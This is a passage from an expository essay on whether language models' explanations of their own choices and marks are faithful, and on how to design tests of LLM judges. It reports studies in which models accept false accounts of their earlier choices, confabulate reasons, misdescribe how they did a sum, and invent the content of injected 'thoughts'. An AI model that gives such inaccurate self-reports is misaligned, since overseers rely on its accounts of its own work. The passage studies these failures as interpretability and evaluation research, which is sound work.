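DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 1.5% of the false accounts when its reasons were visible, but acceptance jumped when they were removed. Removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance in only four of the 15 models, although the paper's summary presents the jump as the general result. One model accepted fewer false accounts without its reasons, and six caught nearly all of them either way.

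The table's comparison is unfair to people, because the workers could no longer see what they had chosen, while the models could look up the letter in the transcript. Looking it up correctly is no evidence that a model knows why it chose B. Changing the letter in the model's own turn would be closer to swapping the photograph, because the record itself would then be wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false accounts in a pilot, but Wu prints an example in which it went along with one. The model had chosen B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After the user's false remark, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and complained that B went off on a confusing tangent. The second set of reasons can't have produced the original choice, because they support A.

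The model may have noticed the switch and argued for A anyway, either because it had changed its mind or because it read the question as a request to make the case for A. In another condition, the user stated the model's choice correctly, but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering. Across the 13 models for which Wu ran this condition correctly, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Most of these models could report their choice accurately but still abandoned it.

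Wu also reports that models accepted false accounts more often when their first preference was weak, which would make sense if models had little reason to defend a close decision. However, Wu didn't measure how close the decisions were. Wu counted a preference as weak when the model had picked the reply that human annotators rejected, but a model can strongly prefer a reply that annotators reject.

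### A reason has to exist before a model can report it

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a game where there was no earlier choice to explain. Shkolnikov gave each model a list of ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and, after some further questions, asked which option it had chosen. Over many runs, the answers ranged across all ten.

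None of those answers can have been a memory of a secret choice. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, and every run had the same text up to the final question. If one run then answers 3 and another 7, the model's internal state was still the same in both when "DONE" appeared. The difference arose only when the software drew an answer from the model's probabilities. The model may have been more likely to give certain answers all along, but that tendency was the same in every run, so it can't have been a secret choice of 7 in one of them.

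When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let the software draw a choice and left it in the conversation. When asked again, the models favoured the same choice in about 99% of cases. So the models reliably report a choice once the text contains one.

Once a choice was in the conversation, the models explained that choice, whatever it was. In a control condition, the prompt included a statement that the model had picked option 8 because it was even-numbered. When asked why it had chosen 8, the model repeated that reason.

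The paper reports no success rate for the explanations. It also required them to begin "I chose index N because" so that a program could extract the number, which makes the number easier to check than the reason. A model can repeat a reason in its prompt just by reading it. The model had never chosen option 8, so the supplied reason was as fictional as any it might have made up. The control shows that a model can later report a reason written down early, but not that such a reason influenced the choice.

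A poem also gives a model more to base a reason on than a list of numbers does. Nothing about option 7 makes it a better secret than option 3, but by the time a model marks the ferry poem, it has processed the rhymes, the metre and the harbour image, and any of them may have affected the mark. The number game shows that a model's ability to give a reason doesn't prove it had that reason earlier. It doesn't show whether the reasons a model gives for a mark actually affected the mark.

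### Asking for the reasons first

Developers often tell a model to explain before it scores, partly in the hope of seeing how it arrives at the score, but this instruction can change the score. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a survey about affordable housing. Three open models answered as imaginary American residents, each with a given political party and housing situation. They said whether they would support or vote for a development planned an eighth of a mile from home, and one planned two miles away.

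The researchers ran 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. Each set had four questions, which gave 360 comparisons between each explanation format and the choice alone.

| Model | Choices that differed when the explanation came second | Choices that differed when the explanation came first |
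|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is a baseline. An explanation that comes after a choice can't have influenced it, so the differences in that column must have other causes, such as random sampling or the changed instructions. Phi-4 was so inconsistent that a fifth of its choices differed even when the explanation came afterward. Putting the explanation first added only about 9 percentage points for Phi-4, compared with about 34 for Gemma.

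On a four-point scale of support, explaining first lowered Gemma's answers by 0.356 points on average and Qwen's by 0.161. Phi-4's average fell by only 0.011, which hides the effect of the order on its individual choices. Of those choices, 15.3% became less supportive and 14.4% became more so, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

The order matters because a model computes its choice from all the text before it, including any explanation. Without an explanation, it gives the poem *p* in context *c* a mark *s* with probability P(*s* | *c*, *p*). If it first writes an explanation *e*, the probability of the mark becomes

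Σ P(*e* | *c*, *p*) × P(*s* | *c*, *p*, *e*)

where the sum runs over every explanation it might write. Nothing in the way a model works forces the two probabilities to be equal. Suppose a model gives the ferry poem an average of 7 when asked for a mark alone. Asked to explain first, it starts with the harbour image 60% of the time and then gives a 5, and starts with the rhymes 40% of the time and then gives an 8. Its average mark is now 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. Neither the model nor the poem has changed.

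The explanations from Cai and colleagues' models suggest how this might happen. The models mentioned distance more often when they explained before choosing than when they explained afterwards, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Distance is easy to put into words, and writing it down can give it more weight in the choice, as may have happened with the joke in a cat poster when students wrote down their reasons. But Cai and colleagues didn't test whether mentioning distance caused the new choices, and they caution against reading the explanations as a record of the models' reasoning.

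Asking a model to explain and then score therefore produces a new judgement, which the written reasons could have affected, rather than revealing the judgement behind the score it would otherwise have given. The reasons may not have affected the judgement in a particular case. Most choices stayed the same in all three models, and a model that was going to oppose the development anyway may have written an explanation to match. The effect may also be larger or smaller for marks given to a text, since these were survey answers from fairly small models playing a role.

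### A fluent diagnosis from a poor judge

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason not to trust a model's judgement more just because the model gives a thoughtful account of its mistake. Lee gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The youngest writer was the most formal and the oldest the most casual, contrary to stereotype. After each attempt, Lee revealed the right ages in the same conversation and asked the model why it had matched the answers as it did.

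The table shows each model's accuracy and stated confidence when it received no background information about the texts. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column shows how many explanations from three versions of the task contained "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
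| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, yet its explanations were by far the most self-critical. One, for example, described its mistake in taking an enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't indicate how good its judgement is.

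The evidence for a general rule is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models mentioned stereotypes more often, although they had fewer mistakes to explain. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek but hardly mentioned stereotypes, so a high error rate isn't enough to produce such explanations. The count may mostly reflect how each model tends to phrase an apology. It also covers only one group of words, and the study uses only three short texts. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model which explains its errors well isn't necessarily a good judge.

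DeepSeek's confessions could even be accurate. When it wrote them, the conversation already contained the correct ages and the clues it had cited for its guesses, so any attentive reader could have worked out that it had relied on a stereotype. DeepSeek would then be like the critic who admits to going by the daughter's mood, because it would give the right reason without helping with the verdict. A confession also couldn't improve the next attempt, since every session began without any record of the earlier ones.

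### Checking a report against the activations

All these experiments change what a model reads and compare what it writes. Researchers can sometimes also examine a model's internal computation to see how it reached an answer, and compare that with the model's own account. The best-known example comes from the 2025 Anthropic study that found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

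The school method is valid and gives 95, so nobody could have caught the mistake by reading the explanation. The model had probably learned to add from many sums and to explain addition from many explanations, so its explanation didn't have to match its method. However, someone who asks how to get 95 usually wants the school method, so the model may have been explaining how to do the sum rather than how it had done it. The tracing also used a simplified stand-in for the model, which may have missed part of the computation. And a single worked example can't show how often models misdescribe themselves.

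Lindsey cites failures of this kind as evidence that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate, and sets four conditions a report must meet to count as introspection. The first two, accuracy and a causal link to the state described, resemble Comșa and Shanahan's. The third is that the state must not influence the report by way of text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own harsh comments and concludes that it disliked the poem would fail this condition. The fourth is that the model must register the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

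Lindsey planted the word "bread" in a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. He changed the model's answer by altering only its activations from before the reply. The text stayed the same, so rereading it can't explain the change. This rules out the view that a model can only answer questions about its earlier output as an outside reader would.

The model's claim to have meant the word was still false, and the mechanism may be narrow. The model could be checking whether a word fits the activations before it, without keeping a record of an intention. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two models that performed best, this ability was most sensitive to changes at an earlier layer than the layers that mattered most for two of the other abilities Lindsey tested. This suggests that the abilities don't all come from one general faculty of introspection.

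In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. When he injected nothing, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Even in the successful trials, researchers can verify only the detection and the name, and the model may have invented other details, such as that the thought felt too intense.

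### Real detection, invented content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in no more than 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. In trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), neither model reported one.

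Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly sensed the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "ship" for "harbour". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the content.

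Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers put the name of the injected concept into the model's own earlier reply. At the layers where this helped most, it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by 11.4. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and the model mentioned the right concept far less often. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from the injection pushing the model to talk about the concept as it writes.

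Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model's late layers often pointed to the right concept, which seems to conflict with this. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

The paper's own controls also weaken the headline rates. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, the injection led Qwen to answer yes in 29% of trials when asked if it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections in another model as often as in itself. Some of the apparent detection is therefore a tendency to answer yes to strange questions, although at the better settings Qwen reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any other question. The rates also exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which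 strong injections often cause.

If something similar happens when a model grades a poem, it might react to uneven metre but cite the harbour image, because critics usually complain about worn images. So far this is only an analogy, because a pattern researchers force into the activations disturbs the model much more crudely than a bad line does.

### What would falsify a claim about an explanation?

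A model that has just read about the daughter's smile would probably represent it in its activations while explaining the 8, even if the smile had no effect on the explanation. Finding that representation is therefore weak evidence that the smile shaped the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims that a representation shaped an explanation, and tries it out on a case where the cause of the answer is known.

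Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence raised the rate at which they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, they credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. The models may compose the other explanations without using the sentence about the expert, or the sentence may influence those explanations without appearing in them. The text looks the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations.

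Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Each kind can also appear when the model doesn't use the information, so the proposal is to pair each with a control that could detect such cases.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the expert's effect on the explanation | The components matter for any fluent text | Other components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
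| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a prompt where the expert named a different option |
| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named, and altering it changes the explanation | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

What counts is the difference between the real intervention and its control:

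specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(control)

The main test uses the third kind of evidence. Δ measures how far an intervention moves the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, and a value of 1 means the intervention moves it as far as rewriting the expert's sentence would. A result passes only if the real effect is distinguishable from zero, the control's effect is close to zero, and the control reproduces less than half of the real effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval.

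None of the three models passed, though some of the results would have looked convincing without the controls. In one experiment, copied activations shifted the explanation by 0.194 when they came from the original prompt and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt in which the expert had named another option, so nearly all of the shift came from the copying itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations almost perfectly predicted which option the expert had named, and erasing it had a clear effect of 0.0028. Erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A random direction with similar statistical properties had a smaller effect than the original direction, and many researchers would have accepted that comparison as confirmation.

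A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. But the real intervention altered its activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, so the larger effect may just reflect a larger disturbance. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with this objection and doesn't adjust the rule.

By design, meeting the standard is necessary to claim that the information shaped the explanation, but doesn't prove it. Failing leaves the claim unestablished rather than disproved, because the influence may run through an untested part of the model. The rule is sensible, although the cut-off of one half is a matter of choice. The experiment is a modest test of it. The largest effect was about 0.3% of what rewriting the sentence achieves, and the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed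 with the answer, so even a clean pass couldn't have shown which of the two changes was responsible.

Lederman and Mahowald's questions about hands and cows are controls of this type for the injection studies. They check whether the injection affects only reports about injections or responses to any odd claim. Without these controls, the 53.9% result would have looked much better than it is.

### Can training make the reasons more accurate?

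If models often misreport their reasons, developers could try to train them to report more accurately. This requires decisions whose true causes are known, which are rare. Nobody knows, for example, how much weight a model gives to metre or imagery when it marks a poem. To get around this, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between things such as flats or loans by giving each feature a randomly set weight. They then asked the models how much each feature mattered and compared the answers with the true weights. The reports were fairly accurate, and further training on reporting improved them, including for decisions that the training had not covered.

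Lederman and Mahowald list two other groups that have trained models to report their internal states, as well as related work without such training. According to their summary, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that a model can have information about itself that an observer of its outputs lacks.

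These results count against the idea that models can only make up reasons. But a lasting habit, such as preferring quiet flats, is easier to report than the cause of a single mark. A model could correctly report that it generally gives weight to metre and still be wrong that metre lowered the ferry poem's mark by two points. Training on reports also carries a risk if the trainers reward explanations that sound right to them, as they would have done with the school method in the addition example.

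## How should a test be built, and what would each result show?

A test of why the daughter's two marks differed should independently vary who wrote the poem and where it appears in the conversation, while keeping everything else the same.

### Four conversations for each brief

The tester starts with forty briefs like the daughter's, such as a poem for a ferry pilot's retirement, a neighbour's wedding or the closing of a village school. The model under test writes one poem for each brief, with hidden reasoning switched off so that no reasoning is lost between writing and marking. A second model of similar ability also writes a poem for each brief, which gives forty pairs.

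Each poem then goes into two conversations. In one, the brief is in a user turn, the poem follows in an assistant turn, and a new user turn asks for a mark. In the other, a single user turn contains the brief, the poem and the same request. The request uses the phrase "the poem above" in both, because "your poem" would label the model as the author. Neither conversation includes a user's opinion of the poem.

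The rubric also stays the same, and it should require one overall mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark school essays in Portuguese and English. When six of the cheaper models gave several sub-marks in one reply, the sub-marks rose and fell together more than the essays justified, which psychologists call the halo effect. Asking for each sub-mark in a separate conversation roughly halved the effect. A tester who wants separate marks for rhyme and imagery should therefore ask for them in separate conversations.

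The fresh judge must be the same model as the writer. Guey and Bougault used a different model, so the gap they measured combined the effect of authorship with the difference in strictness between the models. They suggest having every other model judge each draft, which would reduce the influence of one unusually strict judge, but the other models could still be stricter on average than the writer.

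Adding more poems wouldn't solve this either. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in benchmark scores into parts. The parts due to individual questions and random sampling shrink as questions are added, but the part due to a judge's habitual strictness does not. In the paper's data, the same small Qwen model's answers averaged 8.39 out of 10 with Llama as the judge and 5.99 with Claude, a wider gap than the daughter's.

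A new version of the same model can also judge differently. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay mark by 133 points out of 1,000, and a provider withdrew another model halfway through. The tester should fix the exact version and run the four kinds of conversation in random order. If all the fresh conversations ran a week later, a model update could be mistaken for an effect of context.

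### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these average marks, which are invented.

| | Assistant turn | Fresh user turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own poems | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| The other model's poems | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The other model's poems gain 0.4 from standing in the assistant turn, although the judge didn't write them. This is the effect of position alone. The judge's own poems gain 0.9, so the extra for its own work is

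(7.8 − 6.9) − (7.2 − 6.8) = 0.5

A tester who used only the model's own poems would have attributed the whole 0.9 gain to authorship. Subtracting the gain for the other model's poems removes the effect of any difference between the two formats that affects both authors' scores equally, such as the number of turns.

The next step is to find out whether the 0.5 could be chance. The tester works out the extra separately for each of the forty pairs, then looks at how much the results vary. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the 95% interval for the average is

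0.5 ± 1.96 × 1.2/√40 = 0.5 ± 0.37

or about 0.13 to 0.87. The interval excludes zero, so the data support some extra for the model's own poems, but they fit a trivial effect almost as well as a large one. Halving the width of the interval would take 160 pairs. With only ten pairs, the interval would run from −0.24 to 1.24, and the tester could conclude very little.

The subtraction doesn't correct for any difference in quality between the two sets of poems. In the code study by Khullar and colleagues, bad patches gained more than good ones. If the same is true of poems and the judge's own are worse, they will gain more for that reason, so human readers who don't know who wrote each poem should rate both sets beforehand. The equally weak model that Roytburg and colleagues use as a baseline serves the same purpose.

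### Leniency or loss of discrimination?

A rise of 0.9 can mean two quite different things. Write the model's mark for a poem as

*r* = *a* + *bq* + noise

where *q* is the poem's quality, *a* is how generous the judge is, and *b* is how strongly its marks respond to quality. A change of context may raise *a*, which is leniency, or lower *b*, which is a loss of discrimination. It may also do both.

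To see the difference, the tester needs poems of the same kind at several levels of quality. Suppose she takes one poem and makes four worse versions, each with one more spoiled line than the last. She sets *q* = 0 for the middle version, so the intact poem has *q* = 2 and the worst version has *q* = −2. The marks below are invented.

| Spoiled lines | Fresh context: 5 + *q* | More lenient: 6 + *q* | Less discriminating: 6 + 0.5*q* |
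|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The average mark rises by one point in both of the right-hand columns. The lenient judge still marks neighbouring versions a full point apart. The less discriminating judge marks them only half a point apart, so chance will more often reverse their order. It also gives the intact poem the same 7 as before, so a test that used only good poems would not detect the problem.

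Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, makes the same distinction for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the model only says whether a poem is good enough to read out. Let *H* be the share of intact poems it passes and *F* the share of spoiled ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

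*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the model separates intact poems from spoiled ones, and the criterion *c* measures how demanding the model is. If the model passes 84% of the intact poems and 16% of the spoiled ones, *d′* is about 2 and *c* is 0. If it passes 93% and 31%, *d′* is still about 2 but *c* falls to −0.5, which means the model has only become more lenient. If it passes 84% and 50% instead, *c* is again −0.5 but *d′* drops to 1.

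Measuring only a model's criterion, or only its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, can mislead because the same change may affect both. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials. Raising the sampling temperature shifted the models' criterion, as expected, but also changed this ability.

Model judges are usually checked by how well their marks correlate with human marks, but correlation doesn't detect leniency. The correlations for Sunkavalli's twelve judges all fell between 0.47 and 0.56 on 977 Brazilian exam essays, yet the most generous judge's average was 219 points out of 1,000 above the harshest one's. Using 100 essays with human marks to correct each judge's average helped a good deal, but this shifts all of a judge's marks by the same amount, so it can't fix disagreements about particular essays. At a pass mark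 of 600, one harsh judge had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, going by the human marks. The correction cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed 16% that had failing human marks.

### Damaging the poems in steps

The tester can't measure *q* directly, but she can make a poem worse on purpose, for example by replacing a good line with a cliché, breaking the metre in one line, or shuffling the stanzas. This requires longer poems than the daughter's, since four lines leave little to shuffle. The tester then puts each version in both the assistant turn and a fresh user turn, and compares the two slopes.

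*What is Good?* (2026) ran a similar test on literary prose, damaging passages in different ways and recording how far a model's scores fell. The scores fell unevenly, and the pattern differed between authors. Passages by Gabriel García Márquez kept their scores under most single kinds of damage and dropped only when several were combined. Under combined damage, every author's work scored between 2 and 5. Scores may fall just as unevenly along a ladder of poems, so the tester should look at the score at each step before fitting a straight line.

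The study also tested whether combined damage did more harm than the separate kinds added together. It describes a *p*-value of 0.99 as one that "rejects" this idea, but it is more accurate to say that the data did not support it.

The test pieces need to differ in quality by small steps. Sawicki and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rank poems in sets of fifteen, with 15 as the best place. The good poems averaged 11.65, the medium ones 9.06 and the bad ones 3.33, so Claude separated bad from medium much more clearly than medium from good. If the test used only magazine verse and beginners' verse, almost any judge would look discriminating in either context.

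Readers should also confirm that the deliberate damage made each text worse. Reordering the stanzas of a list poem, for example, may do no harm. Human marks can't easily replace deliberate damage, because they contain errors. Sunkavalli's judges seemed to compress the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But an essay can land in the weakest fifth because a human marked it too harshly, and a second marker would then tend to score it higher even without compressing the scale.

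Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays with two human marks per essay, using one mark to sort the essays and the other to measure the gap. The compression remained in two sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth.

Damaged poems in the assistant turn pose a problem because the model didn't write the damaged lines. It may treat them as foreign and score them lower for that reason, which would hide a loss of ability to tell good poems from weak ones. The model could instead write the weaker versions itself, in separate conversations. Alternatively, it could generate twenty poems for each brief, which readers would then sort by quality. The differences in quality would be smaller, but the model would have written every word.

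### Editing what the model praised

The same method can test whether the reasons the model gives for its mark actually affected it. In the original conversation, the model praised the ferry poem's ending as warm without being sugary. If the ending helped to raise the mark, flattening it should lower the mark more than flattening a line the model didn't mention.

The tester makes two edited versions of the poem, one with a flat last line and one with an equally flat second line, and has the model mark the original and both edits in fresh contexts. Suppose the original averages 6.9, the version with the flat ending 5.9 and the version with the flat second line 6.6. The flat ending lowers the mark by 1.0 and the flat second line by 0.3, and the difference of 0.7 is evidence that the ending in particular affects the mark. If both edits lowered the mark by 0.6, the test would give no special support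 to the stated reason.

It is hard to make two lines equally flat. Last lines matter more than second lines in most poems, so a flat ending might lower the rating more than a flat second line even if the model's praise had been random. Over forty poems, the tester can compare how much a flat ending lowers the rating when the model had praised the ending and when it had praised something else. Readers who don't know what the model said should also confirm that the edits are about equally bad.

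In a fresh context, the model can't see its earlier praise, so it can't simply defend it. But the model gave its reason in the original conversation, where something else may have affected the mark. The tester should therefore also put each edited version into a copy of that conversation that stops just before the mark. If a flat ending lowers the mark in the fresh context but not in the copy, the ending can matter to this model but probably wasn't why it gave the 8. Telling the model that it gave a different mark, as Wu did with choices, would instead test whether it checks what it said.

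The reason may still be true even if the test result is negative. If a warm ending or plain rhymes would each be enough for the model to favour a poem, removing one will have little effect while the other remains, even though both played a part. Removing each alone and both together would reveal this.

A positive result doesn't prove introspection, because the ending might be the feature that anyone would mention. To check this, the tester can show a second model only the poem and its mark, and ask it to guess which feature explains the mark. The tester then edits that feature too, and sees whether the second model's guesses predict falls in the mark as well as the first model's own reasons do.

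### Marks that change on a rerun

Repeating a conversation word for word can produce a different mark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, score 58 answers 50 times each on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, so most single marks fell within 1.2 points of their average. If the marks from the daughter's model vary by the same amount, two marks for the same poem will differ by more than about 1.7 points only one time in twenty, so her gap of 2 is unlikely to be pure chance.

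However, the answers in this study were all good, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4. Marks that close to the top have little room to vary, so marks for a middling poem may vary more.

Yagubyan also reports that 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise, while Sunkavalli's figure for reruns is 7.8%. Part of this gap arises because the percentage depends on how much the texts differ, and Sunkavalli's school essays differed far more than Yagubyan's 58 good answers. In absolute terms, Sunkavalli's reruns had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, or 0.43 on a ten-point scale.

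*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that models' ratings had low consistency across reruns on a range of tasks. Newer models may be more consistent, since Qwen 3 did better than Llama 3.1, but the newer, larger models still often fell short of the usual standards.

Averaging several runs helps quickly. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-flight problem five times each. The reliability of a single score, where 1 means no noise, was 0.748, and the reliability of the five-run average was 0.937. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula. If one score has reliability *R*, the average of *k* scores has reliability

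*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

For the poem test, the extra for the model's own work combines four marks, so it collects noise from all four. If each is a single mark with a standard deviation of 0.6, chance alone gives the extra a standard deviation of

√(4 × 0.6²) = 1.2

which is the whole of the variation in the worked example. With five runs of each conversation, this part falls to 0.54. If nothing else varied, the interval around 0.5 would shrink from ±0.37 to ±0.17. In practice, some poems will really gain more than others, and only more poems can average that out.

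Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely word, is an easy way to reduce variation between runs, but it doesn't remove it. In a test by Yagubyan, where models chose the better of two answers, this cut the share of runs that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Testing at temperature zero can hide the effect the tester is looking for. Suppose a model gives a poem a 7 with 90% probability and an 8 with 10% in a fresh context, but 55% and 45% when the poem is in the assistant turn. At temperature zero, both marks are 7. At the normal temperature, the averages are 7.1 and 7.45. If the model's probabilities are available, as they are for open models, the tester can calculate these averages directly, without reruns.

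### High marks and missing briefs

Marks near the top of the scale can hide a bias, as with the stories that already had full marks. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10. A cap can also distort the comparison between authors. If the judge's own poems start at 9.5 and the other model's at 8.5, its own have less room to rise, so a real bias towards them may not show in the marks.

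A cap on the marks may make plain leniency look like a loss of discrimination, which is one possible explanation for the code results. The tester should run a small pilot and adjust the rubric until the fresh marks are near the middle of the scale. She can then check whether the slopes still differ among the versions that score well below 10 in both contexts.

Pilots can reveal other faults too. Guey and Bougault's first pilot showed models several similar corrections to the same draft. In about half of the rejections, the models objected that another edit had already dealt with the problem, so the rejections gave little evidence of whether the models were defending their drafts. The researchers switched to one correction per draft, and acceptance rose from about 44% to 84%.

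All four conversations should include the brief. To measure how much the brief contributes, the tester can add a fifth conversation without it. A sixth can restore the daughter's remark about the last line. Her original comparison then breaks down as follows, again using invented averages.

| Conversation | Average mark | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Own poem, assistant turn, brief and smile | 8.1 | |
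| The same without the smile | 7.8 | −0.3 |
| Fresh context with the brief | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Fresh context without the brief | 6.4 | −0.5 |

The smile accounts for 0.3 of the 1.7-point gap, position for 0.4, authorship for 0.5 and the brief for 0.5. The brief's share is justified, but the smile's is debatable. The shares might differ if the tester removed these factors in another order, because the brief could matter more in one position than in the other.

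### Choosing poems the model already liked

Suppose a tester asks for five poems, has the model mark each one in the conversation, and keeps the one with the highest mark. If she then has the model mark that poem again in a new conversation, the second mark will be lower on average, even if context has no effect. If the five poems are equally good and marks vary between runs by 0.6 points, the highest of the five marks will on average be 0.7 points above the poem's true level. Marking the same poem again in the original conversation would also lower its mark by 0.7 points on average.

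When a model scores the same texts again, the top score often goes to a different one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables, then repeated the scoring twice. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of attempts, but the same attempts got the top score all three times for only 16 tables.

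Psychologists spent half a century on a subtler version of this problem. In the free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956, people rank a set of objects, choose between two they ranked close together, and rank the set again. The chosen object usually rises in the ranking and the rejected one falls. Researchers took this "spread" as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spread would appear even if nobody's tastes changed. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what a person likes, and the choice gives further information about it. Suppose that everyone first rates object *i* above object *j* by an amount *D*. If tastes are stable, the gap will still average *D* the second time. But those who chose *i* probably like it more, relative to *j*, than those who chose *j*, so

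average second gap among those who chose *i* > *D* > average second gap among those who chose *j*

The chosen object's lead has grown in the first group, and in the second, the chosen object *j* has risen relative to *i*. Both changes count as spread, even though no one has changed their mind.

Chen and Risen then tested 80 students with fifteen art prints. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half afterwards. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice can't have caused the spread in the second group, because those students hadn't chosen yet.

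In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places in the first group and 0.94 in the second (*p* = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have had some effect of its own, but without the second group, researchers would have attributed the whole spread to it.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, although a more limited version holds. They also point out that spread appears in experiments where people choose blindly, which should avoid the problem. The correction applies to the proof and does not invalidate the experiments, since the students who chose last did show spread.

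Johansson et al. (2013) used choice blindness, the method with the swapped photographs, and report evidence that choices can affect later preferences. The method suits the question well because the experimenter hands people the face they rejected, so the "choice" they then defend is not evidence that they already preferred that face.

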